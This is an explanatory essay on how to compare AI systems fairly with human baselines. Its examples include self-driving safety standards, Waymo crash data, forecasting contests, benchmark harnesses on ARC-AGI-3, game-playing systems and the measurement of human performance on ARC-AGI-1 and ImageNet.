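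Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought even the "careful and competent" standard was too low, given what the technology might be capable of. The Act would allow a higher standard, but the department replied that nobody had defined a measurable one. When it asked people to describe driving that was better than careful and competent, many listed the same behaviour for both. It added that a draft United Nations regulation also uses the careful and competent standard, and that stricter British rules would probably delay the vehicles' introduction and any resulting reduction in deaths.

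These are decent reasons, but the phrase is still vague. People in public workshops that the department commissioned often found it ambiguous, and one suggested using the advanced driving exam instead. Dutch officials are considering a much more definite standard for cars that keep themselves in lane. They define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Most people who drive carefully to work every day would probably not get in, so the phrase may refer to quite different drivers in Britain and the Netherlands.

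The draft also sets no numerical standard, such as a percentage reduction in collisions or a rank among the safest drivers. The department says such a standard would need far more miles of driving than early British trials can supply, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to let a vehicle on the road. It proposes instead to judge behaviour against ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and driving predictably. It believes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. That may be true, but a car could signal, slow down and keep its distance like a good driver and still fail in some way that no human would. The department acknowledges that self-driving cars may bring new kinds of risk. The government will have to report on their safety every year, but only after they are on the road.

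### Waymo's two human drivers

Far more driverless miles have been recorded in the United States. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes crash figures for five urban areas, where its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its cars with the average driver in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 82% fewer that injured anyone and 82% fewer that set off an airbag. The first figure means about 3 serious crashes where average drivers would have had about 58. Waymo (2026) reported nearly the same reductions (94%, 82% and 82%) in its previous update, which covered the more than 220 million miles driven by the end of March.

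Waymo produced these figures about its own product, but it has to report its crashes to the American road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can check the calculations. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because police never hear about roughly a third of them. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about three quarters lower than the human rate. It makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

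The average driver's crash rate also varies a lot from place to place. On the kind of streets Waymo uses, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's cars have 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix. That is a 90% reduction in San Francisco and a 71% reduction in Phoenix, although the cars crash slightly less often in Phoenix. The percentages differ mainly because the human rates differ, but someone who saw only the percentages would probably conclude that the cars drive better in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts the comparison for where in each city its cars drive, but so far not for the time of day, and people crash more often late at night.

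Waymo says it compares its cars with average drivers to find out how the cars affect the status quo. This is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow them, since drunk and distracted drivers are on its roads. The British Act uses a different comparison, which leaves those drivers out. Waymo also says that its crash figures don't establish whether the cars are safe enough, and that it decides this separately before releasing each version of its software.

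Waymo also compares its system with an imaginary human driver who is sober and always looking at the danger, to see how well each avoids collisions. It calls this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The Department for Transport suggests that a model like this may resemble a careful and competent driver, under some definitions. In one way, it is a stricter standard than any real group of people could set, because even good drivers glance at the radio. Waymo can't work out a crash rate for NIEON because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive.

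The crash figures for average drivers also allow a rough comparison between Waymo and careful drivers. To match Waymo, a person would need to have at least 80% fewer injury crashes than the average driver. The median driver in Shariff and colleagues' survey claimed a reduction of only 66%, though for all accidents and not just those that injure someone, so even people who drive as well as they think they do might not match Waymo. Careful drivers also sometimes get hit by careless ones. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and among the crash types with a clear result, this is the one where its advantage over humans is smallest. Waymo's cars are probably safer than careful, competent drivers on these particular American streets, but this is an inference and no one has measured it.

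A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi may want to know how often taxis crash, but Waymo says there are no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers in enough detail. Many new cars warn the driver or brake by themselves, so Morris and colleagues think it would be more informative to compare a self-driving car with a person who has such help. The insurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on a comparison like this, using insurance claims for the latest generation of human-driven cars.

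### One forecaster or a crowd

Human forecasters range from the general public to superforecasters, and the gap between them depends on the question. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the best system could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The median member of the public predicted 3 hours, the median expert 3.4 and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's forecast was already too low, and the superforecasters' looked likely to prove too low as well. An AI could match the best humans on a question like that and still be of little use for planning the next year.

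Live contests show fairly clearly that bots had not matched professional forecasters by the middle of 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, gives results for four quarterly contests between the two groups, on a scale where zero would be a tie. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −8.9 in the fourth, −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and −20.0 in the second. Only the −8.9 was close enough to zero to be easily explained by chance. The bots didn't catch up over that year, although the trend could be misleading if the questions were harder in some quarters than in others. A later leaderboard in the same review still had the professionals ahead of every individual bot. Models have improved since then, so these results don't establish how well the newest ones would do.

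Several papers have nevertheless claimed that language models beat superforecasters. The review questions these claims because the papers tested the models on events that had already happened. Researchers try to keep the outcomes from the model in such tests, but the outcomes may be in its training data or turn up in a search, which would let it answer correctly without forecasting. Many of the papers report leaks of this sort.

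Even in a live test, the result depends on how many people the AI is compared with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes ForecastBench, a benchmark that tracks how well language models forecast real events. It opens with a disagreement over when AI will match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. A reader objected in a comment that the benchmark compares a single model's forecast with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd of good forecasters will usually do better than most of its members, because some guess too high and others too low, and the median cancels out many of their errors. A model could therefore be a better forecaster than most individual superforecasters and still lose.

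But the comparison is unfair only if the question is whether a model forecasts as well as a person. A government department that can afford to consult thirty superforecasters should want to know whether a model beats their median forecast, because that is what the department would otherwise use. For a small charity that would otherwise ask its treasurer, the model only has to beat the treasurer, which is much easier.

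## Deciding whether an advantage is unfair

After the program beat the city's best taxi driver, Sam stopped arguing about whom it should beat and objected to its map instead. People raise similar objections when a computer reacts in milliseconds, has seen the questions before or costs a lot to run. Some of these objections are good, but whether one is good depends more on what the winner's supporters say the result proves than on the advantage itself.

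A workable rule is that an advantage is unfair only if it would be absent in the situations the claim is about, or if it replaces the ability under test. If Ruth's company claims that its program can take passengers to any address in this city, the map is fair, because the program will have it every working day. If the company claims that the program could find its way around an unmapped city, the map is unfair, because it wouldn't have one there. And if researchers want to know whether a program can learn a street plan by driving around, a map is unfair because it gives the program the plan it is supposed to learn. Ruth and Sam never said which of these claims they were arguing about.

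Testers should either remove an unfair advantage or give it to both sides. They should still report fair advantages that affect how useful the result is to somebody, but they can ignore the rest.

| Advantage | Equalise it when | Report it when | Ignore it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction speed | The claim is about knowledge or strategy, but speed decides who wins | Speed and skill both help and nobody can separate them | The job itself rewards speed, as emergency braking does |
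| Memory and earlier sight of the test | The claim is about unfamiliar problems | The test's format was public before developers finished the system | The job is to recall facts or repeat familiar tasks |
| Computing cost and number of attempts | The claim is about efficiency, or somebody else picks out the right attempt | Anyone might use the result to decide whether to buy the system | The question is whether a machine can do the task at all |
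| Tools and web search | The tool does what the test measures | One side had tools that the other lacked | Each side has the tools it would have in practice |
| Easier input | Reading or seeing the problem is part of the skill | People prepared the input by hand | The system will receive its input in that form anyway |
| Altered rules | The claim is about the ordinary version of the task | Any rule differs from the usual ones | The change affects neither side's chances |

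A company could exploit this rule by narrowing its claim until every advantage is fair, for example by saying only that its program drives well in one city with a particular map. That is fine as long as it doesn't claim more in its advertisements.

### Firestone on matching the limits

Unequal conditions can also make a machine look worse than it is. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. If the same person fails to understand a sentence in Mandarin, they may not know the language. An observer who only counts failures can't tell these two cases apart.

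Psychologists who study babies have had to separate what babies know from what they can physically do. Babies may drop their toys because they don't know that things fall, or just because their hands are clumsy. So researchers showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they already knew that things fall. Fairer conditions can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language and not just the voice.

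Firestone wants people who compare humans with machines to take the same care, and he describes three ways to do it. One is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a photograph that are too small for anyone to notice can make an image-recognition program call a cat a dog, and researchers took this as a sign that such programs see very differently from us. But a person views the photograph on a screen, through eyes that blur fine detail. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the programs, the changes had to be visible to people to fool the programs, and people who glimpsed the altered cat also took it for a dog.

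Testers can also give people the machine's limits, for example by making them choose from its fixed list of labels, as in the experiment that Buckner uses against critics of neural networks. Or they can give each side its own version of the task. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but they suddenly fail if it shrinks slightly further. Programs got worse only gradually, but the patches came from experiments on people. When researchers chose patches for the programs instead, the programs' accuracy dropped suddenly too, which suggests that the choice of patches had made the difference between people and programs look deeper than it was.

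Some differences remained after this treatment. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine performed at or near chance. People learned one of these problems from six examples, while the best network learned almost nothing from a million. Blurry eyesight can't explain this gap, since people did better, and both sides had the same two labels. A later review, *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, accepts the case for fair tests but says it is still unclear how many of the other known differences are real and how many come from unfair comparisons.

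Firestone asks whether machines see and think as people do, and he separates this from the engineer's question of whether they work. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between human-level systems and human-like ones, which make the same sorts of mistakes as people and are unsure about similar things. They add that copying human errors may do harm in tasks such as proving theorems. Someone who wants to know whether a program thinks like a person therefore has a reason to match every human limit possible, even when lacking that limit would be a fair advantage in a job. For example, a calculator with a human's working memory might be an interesting model of a person, but it would be less useful for arithmetic.

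### Watson's buzzer and AlphaStar's clicks

In February 2011 IBM's computer Watson won a two-game match of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, two of the show's greatest champions. Contestants must wait until the host has read the clue and a light comes on, and then the first to press the buzzer gets to answer. Watson received an electronic signal when the light came on and could press its button in about eight milliseconds. People need a couple of tenths of a second to react to a light, though good players try to anticipate it by listening to the host.

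Strong *Jeopardy!* contestants know most of the answers, so winning depends heavily on buzzer speed. Watson's speed was a fair advantage if the claim is that it can win at *Jeopardy!*, because buzzing quickly is part of the game. But IBM also hoped to use the technology in hospitals, where buzzer speed is irrelevant. The advantage was unfair if the claim is that Watson was better than the champions at answering questions. Even when a contestant accepts the rules, as Kasparov did before he lost to Deep Blue, the result can be a poor guide to performance at other tasks.

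The producers could have removed any advantage on the buzzer by having all three contestants write down every answer, as the show already does for one question at the end of each game. Over the match's two games, Jennings and Rutter got both of these questions right and Watson got one. Watson answered "Toronto" to the other, which was about American cities, and Firestone lists this among mistakes that a schoolchild might catch. Two questions are far too few to rank the players, but they were the only ones in the match that all three answered without racing for the buzzer.

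In a strategy game, a faster player can win without having the better strategy. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional StarCraft II players, each by five games to none. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, but during battles it briefly exceeded 1,000, with a precision no human has. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, while people have to move a camera. A version that had to use the camera lost a live game against one of the professionals.

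DeepMind then trained AlphaStar with a camera view and allowed it at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Under those limits it ranked above 99.8% of the players on the game's official ladder. One of the professionals said its control was excellent, but not beyond what a human could achieve. DeepMind was right to add these limits, since people use StarCraft to test planning with incomplete information, and a player who clicks fast enough can win with a mediocre plan. Firestone suggests that such advantages may also explain why machine players' tactics look nonsensical to experts.

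The January figures also show why an average is a poor check for unfair speed. On average, AlphaStar was slower than its opponents. Setting a better limit requires data on what people can do in a few seconds, and for many tasks nobody has that data. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, complain that standardised data on human limits don't exist and propose collecting them. They point out that Turing had already imagined a machine that would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes so that its accuracy didn't give it away in the imitation game.

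Identical rules don't always make a contest fair. In April 2019 OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat the reigning world champions in a version that limited both teams to the same 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. But the program had practised this version for an enormous number of games, while the champions had spent their careers learning the full game, which the program couldn't play. The win was therefore evidence of the program's skill at the restricted version, but not much evidence about ordinary Dota 2.

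### Has it seen this before?

Remembering textbooks is no more unfair for a program than for a doctor. Memory becomes an unfair advantage when the claim is about solving new problems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence of this from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. Given only the description of a bug, models can often name the file that contains it, and they do this far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects. This suggests that they have memorised some of the material. A company using such a model on its own private code would get less help than the score implies.

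A developer can also prepare a model for a type of test without seeing the questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, when the previous record was 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that, unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was developed after the format had become public. On Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzle games, it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, says this is what one would expect from training on this genre of puzzle, though his benchmark can't show what Anthropic trained on.

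People bring preparation too. ARC-AGI-3's human testers had never seen its games, but many adults have spent years playing other video games. An AI system's practice with the genre therefore isn't unfair by itself, but it is a reason to report when the test's format became public, and to try the system on something less familiar before claiming that it can learn any new game.

### Guessing the place without the clues

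In GeoGuessr, players try to work out where a Google Street View picture was taken. In 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's model o3 had identified the exact California beach in one of her photographs, which showed little more than sand, surf and a kite. Commenters suspected that it had used location data hidden in the file, details of where she lived from earlier conversations, or her internet address. Any of these would have let o3 name the beach without recognising it from the photograph.

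Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* describes how Scott Alexander tried to rule out unfair advantages. He took screenshots of his pictures and saved them again in a paint program, which cleared the hidden data, and flipped them left to right to make them harder to match with Street View. The first picture came from Street View, but the rest were his own old photographs, which had never been online. Only one of the pictures was taken within a thousand miles of where he was.

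o3 could still locate some of the pictures, but not all. Given a photograph of a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico, it named the right region, though its guess was about 110 miles off. It placed a heap of rocks in Nepal to within a few kilometres, even though the picture included the flag of an imaginary country. But it put a Californian dormitory in Ohio and a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest. For a close-up of brown river water, the correct river, the Mekong, was its fourth guess. When Alexander added the year of the photograph, o3 guessed the Mekong first, but chose a spot more than a thousand miles from the right one. These few pictures were chosen to be difficult, so they don't show how accurate o3 is on average. The mistakes are some evidence that o3 wasn't cheating, though, because hidden data would have helped it just as much with the lawn as with the rocks.

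Sam Patterson, a highly ranked GeoGuessr player, lost a five-round match to o3 by 22,054 points to 23,179. He had put false coordinates in the image files, so reading them would have misled o3. After critics noticed that o3 had searched the web in two of the rounds, he repeated those rounds without search, and o3 did about as well. Whether search is an unfair advantage depends on the claim being tested. GeoGuessr doesn't allow it, so a test of whether o3 beats strong players at the game should exclude it. A test of whether a stalker could use o3 to find a house from a photograph should include search, because a stalker would use it too.

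Alexander doubts that the match showed how o3 ranks against people. Patterson hadn't used Piper's long instructions, which warn the model about its usual mistakes and, Piper says, improve its guesses considerably. Alexander also found the pictures too easy, with place names visible in about half. On easy pictures most good players get close to the maximum score, so small differences in where they click decide the winner.

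### One model, two scores on the same day

The ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score on each level is the square of the ratio of a human player's actions to the system's, so a system that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1%. A system that takes fewer gets no bonus. At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

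A model takes the test inside a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts, and a harness can contain the solution. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game when researchers gave it a harness made by hand for games they knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Evidently the people who built the harness had already worked out how to play the familiar game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested every model through the same very simple harness to exclude this kind of help.

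OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this harness also wrongly discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

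François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that models from different companies would then be tested under different conditions, but thought this acceptable if the settings and cost were clearly reported. His distinction fits the rule well, because a harness made for the games replaces the ability to learn them, while a general memory setting contains nothing about them.

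When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways and published the results together in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter", which kept the model's reasoning and used compaction. In one run with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels.

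The adapter result is fairer for comparing Astra with people. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and Astra can do something similar when customers use it. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That would favour the standard score of 62.7% if deciding what to write down were part of the ability being tested, but the four abilities the foundation lists are exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score with the standard harness. Much of the standard score therefore seems to measure how well a model copes with losing its memory.

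A third harness let Astra write and run its own code, which it used to build programs that read maps and found routes in individual games. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of a model and its tools. The result would support a claim about what an engineer could get Astra to do, but not one about how Astra compares with an unaided person.

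The standard harness is still the right one for comparing models from different companies, or an old model with a new one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

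The choice of harness may even change which model wins. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results from December, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* gives Fable 5.2 97.72%, presumably with an adapter. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead when each company uses its own settings.

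### A thousand attempts at $3,000 a puzzle

In December 2024 o3 scored 87.5% on the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. People recruited online had averaged about 64% on a similar set. But o3 cost about $3,000 a puzzle, and one later estimate was ten times higher, while hiring a person to solve one would cost about $5. The model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and produced 5.7 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) for 100 puzzles, or about 56,000 per attempt.

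The number of attempts would be an unfair advantage if someone else had picked out the correct one. Anyone can pass a multiple-choice exam with enough guesses and an examiner who reveals which are right. But o3 had to choose its answers without being told which attempts were right, which is closer to a person making many drafts. The result was therefore sound evidence that a machine could solve such puzzles at all, and a critic who dismissed it because of the cost was changing the subject. The cost mattered a lot for any claim about replacing people, since no employer would pay $3,000 for $5 worth of work. It also matters for ARC Prize, whose definition of AGI requires a system to learn skills as efficiently as a human can.

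Costs are hard to compare because people disagree about what to count on the human side. ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-3 testers $115 for a 90-minute session, about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. It also calculated that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain would cost 0.067 cents a game. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, which would be $139 a game even if the run had included all 135 games that the benchmark had at launch. That is about eight times what a tester earned for completing a game, and about 200,000 times the cost of the brain's energy. ARC Prize thinks energy is the closer comparison with AI, but somebody deciding whether to hire a person has to consider that person's pay.

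Companies can also leave things out on the machine's side. People often repeat the claim, based on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark of professional tasks, that models do such work about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. Margondai and colleagues object that this counts only the cost of running the model. Someone still has to specify the task, check the result and fit it into the rest of the work.

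The time allowed can also decide who wins. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Both time limits are fair, but a report that gave only one result could mislead readers whose projects take much more or less time than the limit it used.

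### Tao's olympiad team

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students compete in teams of six but work alone. They get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day and only pen and paper. In July 2025, as AI companies were announcing their results on that year's problems, the mathematician Terence Tao described how a team leader might change these conditions. The leader could give the students several days for each problem, rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, and let them use computers and search the internet. The six could work together, with the leader steering them away from dead ends. The leader could submit only the best of their answers, or quietly withdraw if none was good enough.

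The students would still have written every solution. But Tao thought a team that might not earn bronze under normal conditions could reach gold under some of these. He concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI models with each other, or with the contestants, when each company had chosen its own conditions.

Some of his changes are more serious than others. Extra days are fair if the claim is that a machine can prove difficult theorems, since mathematicians take as long as they need, but unfair if the claim is that it performs like a gold medallist. A leader who steers the students or chooses between their answers supplies some of the mathematical judgment, so this help is unfair under any claim about what the students can do alone. Silent withdrawal is the most serious change, because it makes every published success rate too high and outsiders can't correct for it.

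Google DeepMind's systems worked under very different conditions in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 they reached the silver-medal standard with 28 points out of 42, but Margondai and colleagues note that experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language and that the systems needed days of computing. In 2025 Gemini Deep Think scored 35, which the organisers certified as gold. It worked from the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit. This removed the two most important differences from the students' conditions, although by DeepMind's own account Deep Think explored several solutions in parallel and had some general hints about olympiad problems in its instructions. The parallel attempts resemble Tao's six students conferring, but without a leader directing them. They seem fair if the claim is about what Deep Think can do by itself.

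### When the people are at a disadvantage

The same rule applies when the humans are the ones who lack something. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged about 20%. Margondai and colleagues point out that the physicians were generalists, the cases were unusually hard, and the researchers barred the physicians from using search engines or consulting colleagues.

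A hospital doctor with a baffling patient would search for information and consult colleagues, and would probably refer the patient to a specialist. The 20% is therefore a reasonable measure of what a generalist can diagnose from memory, but it doesn't show that the system is four times as good as doctors at their jobs. We don't know how much of the gap search and colleagues would close, and it may not be most of it. Finding out would require testing a second group of physicians with their usual resources.

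Common advice about fair testing would not have prevented this. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends matching the conditions for people and algorithms as closely as possible, down to the individual questions. But even if neither side could search, the restriction would have hurt the physicians more, because a model has learned much of the medical literature in training, while a generalist relies on looking things up. To support a claim about medical practice, a test should give each side the resources it would have at work, even if those differ.

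Sometimes the humans in a comparison aren't trying very hard. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a 2023 study that compared ChatGPT with physicians who had answered 195 questions on Reddit. Evaluators rated 78% of ChatGPT's answers as good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. Collins takes this as a sign of how weak the human side can be. Physicians who answer strangers in their spare time presumably write less than they would for their own patients. The comparison is reasonably fair for somebody whose only alternative is Reddit, but it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT compares with a visit to the doctor.

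In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had people try a language model's basic task, predicting the next token of a text, in an online game. The people were right about 29% of the time, and even small models did better. The models had practised on billions of examples, while the people had hardly practised at all. Tokens also split text in places where no reader would, so a person may know what the writer is about to say and still guess the next token wrong.

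The result shows that language models are better than people at predicting tokens, and since this is the task itself, their practice is no more unfair than a pianist's. But nobody has to guess fragments in conversation, so the human players' low scores don't measure how well they speak, and we can't conclude that even the small models knew English better than they did. Firestone recommends giving people a machine's limits to find out whether the machine's strange behaviour has an ordinary explanation. The game helps with this by making some of the models' odd mistakes easier to understand, because people also make odd mistakes when they have to read this way.

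## Measuring the humans and placing the system among them

Ruth's company can't claim that its program reaches the cathedral sooner than tourists do until somebody has timed some tourists. Researchers often treat this as the easy half of the experiment. They run the program hundreds of times, ask a few colleagues to try the task, and report how the two compare.

In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines in published evaluations of AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei also worked on, summarises the faults. Samples are small or consist of whoever was easiest to recruit, people and models answer different sets of questions, and researchers don't state how uncertain the result is.

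### How to test the people

Before recruiting anyone, researchers have to decide which people the sample should represent. A score labeled "human" on a chart can come from almost any sample. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on models that play visual games, takes its human scores from four benchmarks that differ in both the people tested and the way they were tested.

| Benchmark | People tested | Score that stands for "human" |
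|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | For each level, a middling number of actions among the first-time players who completed it |
| GameWorld | Two computer science graduate students | The result of the less experienced student |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | The median, with two minutes for each game |
| Baby Vision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | Average accuracy |

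GameWorld's two students attempted all 170 of its tasks, which gives a good measure of those two students but not of how much people differ. Computer science students have also probably played more games than most adults. AI GameStore has a much better sample, but two minutes may not be long enough to learn a new game.

The people being tested also have to try. Someone who earns the same for any answer may click through a dull test, so it helps to pay a bonus for correct answers. They need some practice with the equipment too, or the test will partly measure how quickly they get used to unfamiliar software.

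Burnell and colleagues want to test people and systems under the same conditions, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. (For a claim about real work, it is better to give each side its usual tools.) They also want testers to keep the questions private, so that no system has been trained on them, and somebody independent to check the tasks and results.

The answer key should be checked too. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgment, and put them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed only 45% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness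 69 out of 100 on average. They answered with sliders instead of picking an option, which may account for some of the disagreement. Still, a model that had learned to reproduce this key would outscore nearly everyone by agreeing with whoever wrote it.

Researchers have to report enough for a reader to judge the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any differences between the people's test and the model's, or to explain why they tested no people.

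Studies should describe the AI system as carefully as the people they compare it with, but they often don't. If readers can't tell which system was tested, a careful sample of humans won't help much. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined a collection of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Of the papers available in full text, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of those on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. Yet about half of the audited abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

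### Crowdworkers on ARC-AGI-1

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, measured how well people solve the puzzles in the first ARC-AGI benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants got $10, with a possible $1 bonus for solving a randomly chosen puzzle and describing the solution adequately. Before starting, they watched instructions, solved a practice puzzle and passed a quiz. Most then got five puzzles, with three attempts at each and no time limit.

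The benchmark has two public sets of 400 puzzles each. People solved 76.2% of the puzzles they tried in the training set and 64.2% in the evaluation set, which is harder. An earlier study had found 83.8%, but it used only 40 puzzles from the training set. Charts have mistakenly compared o3's 87.5% with the 76% from the training set. This made o3 look less impressive than it was, because its puzzles were closer to those in the evaluation set.

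The number of attempts matters even more. On their first attempt, people got 59.9% of the training set and 47.8% of the evaluation set right. A model compared with the 64.2% should therefore get three attempts and be told after each one whether it was right.

Dropouts also make the average uncertain. Of the 946 people who started on the evaluation set, 242 didn't finish. The average would be 55.9% if they had failed every puzzle they left undone, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues think both assumptions are unrealistic, and they are surely right. But the 13-point gap still matters, because a study that left out the dropouts without saying so would report a single figure and look more precise.

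Scores also varied widely around the average. A third of the people solved every evaluation puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none, so whatever caused the spread, 64% isn't how a typical person did. Some of the spread is luck, since five puzzles is a short test, and some of the people who solved none may not have tried very hard.

The marking rule alone can change the human score by more than the sampling error. *ARCANA* (2026) is a newer set of 200 puzzles in the same style. Average human accuracy was 59.1% with strict marking (95% confidence interval 55.0% to 63.3%) and 69.7% when the researchers forgave what they judged to be typos (65.7% to 73.7%). Forgiving a wrongly coloured square seems fair if the question is whether people can find the rule, but then a model that makes the same kind of slip should get the same allowance.

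### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

For years, the standard figure for human error in computer vision came from one person. In ImageNet's yearly contest, programs had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as right if any of five guesses was correct. To measure how well people do, the organisers had annotators learn the categories by practising on a few hundred images. According to AI Impacts, the better of two annotators then got 5.1% of 1,500 test images wrong. People usually quote only that figure and leave out the other annotator, who had practised less and got 12.0% of 258 images wrong.

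In December 2015, researchers at Microsoft reported that one of their ResNet models had an error rate of 4.49%, compared with the annotator's 5.1%. This doesn't establish that ResNet was better than even this one person. The annotator would have got a slightly different score on another 1,500 images. The standard error is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.57 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.0% to 6.2%, and ResNet's error rate is inside it. The two also labelled different images, because ResNet's figure comes from the contest's validation set and the annotator's from its test set.

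A combination of several such models won that year's contest with an error rate of 3.57% on the test set. This is below the interval, so a program had probably overtaken the annotator by the end of 2015.

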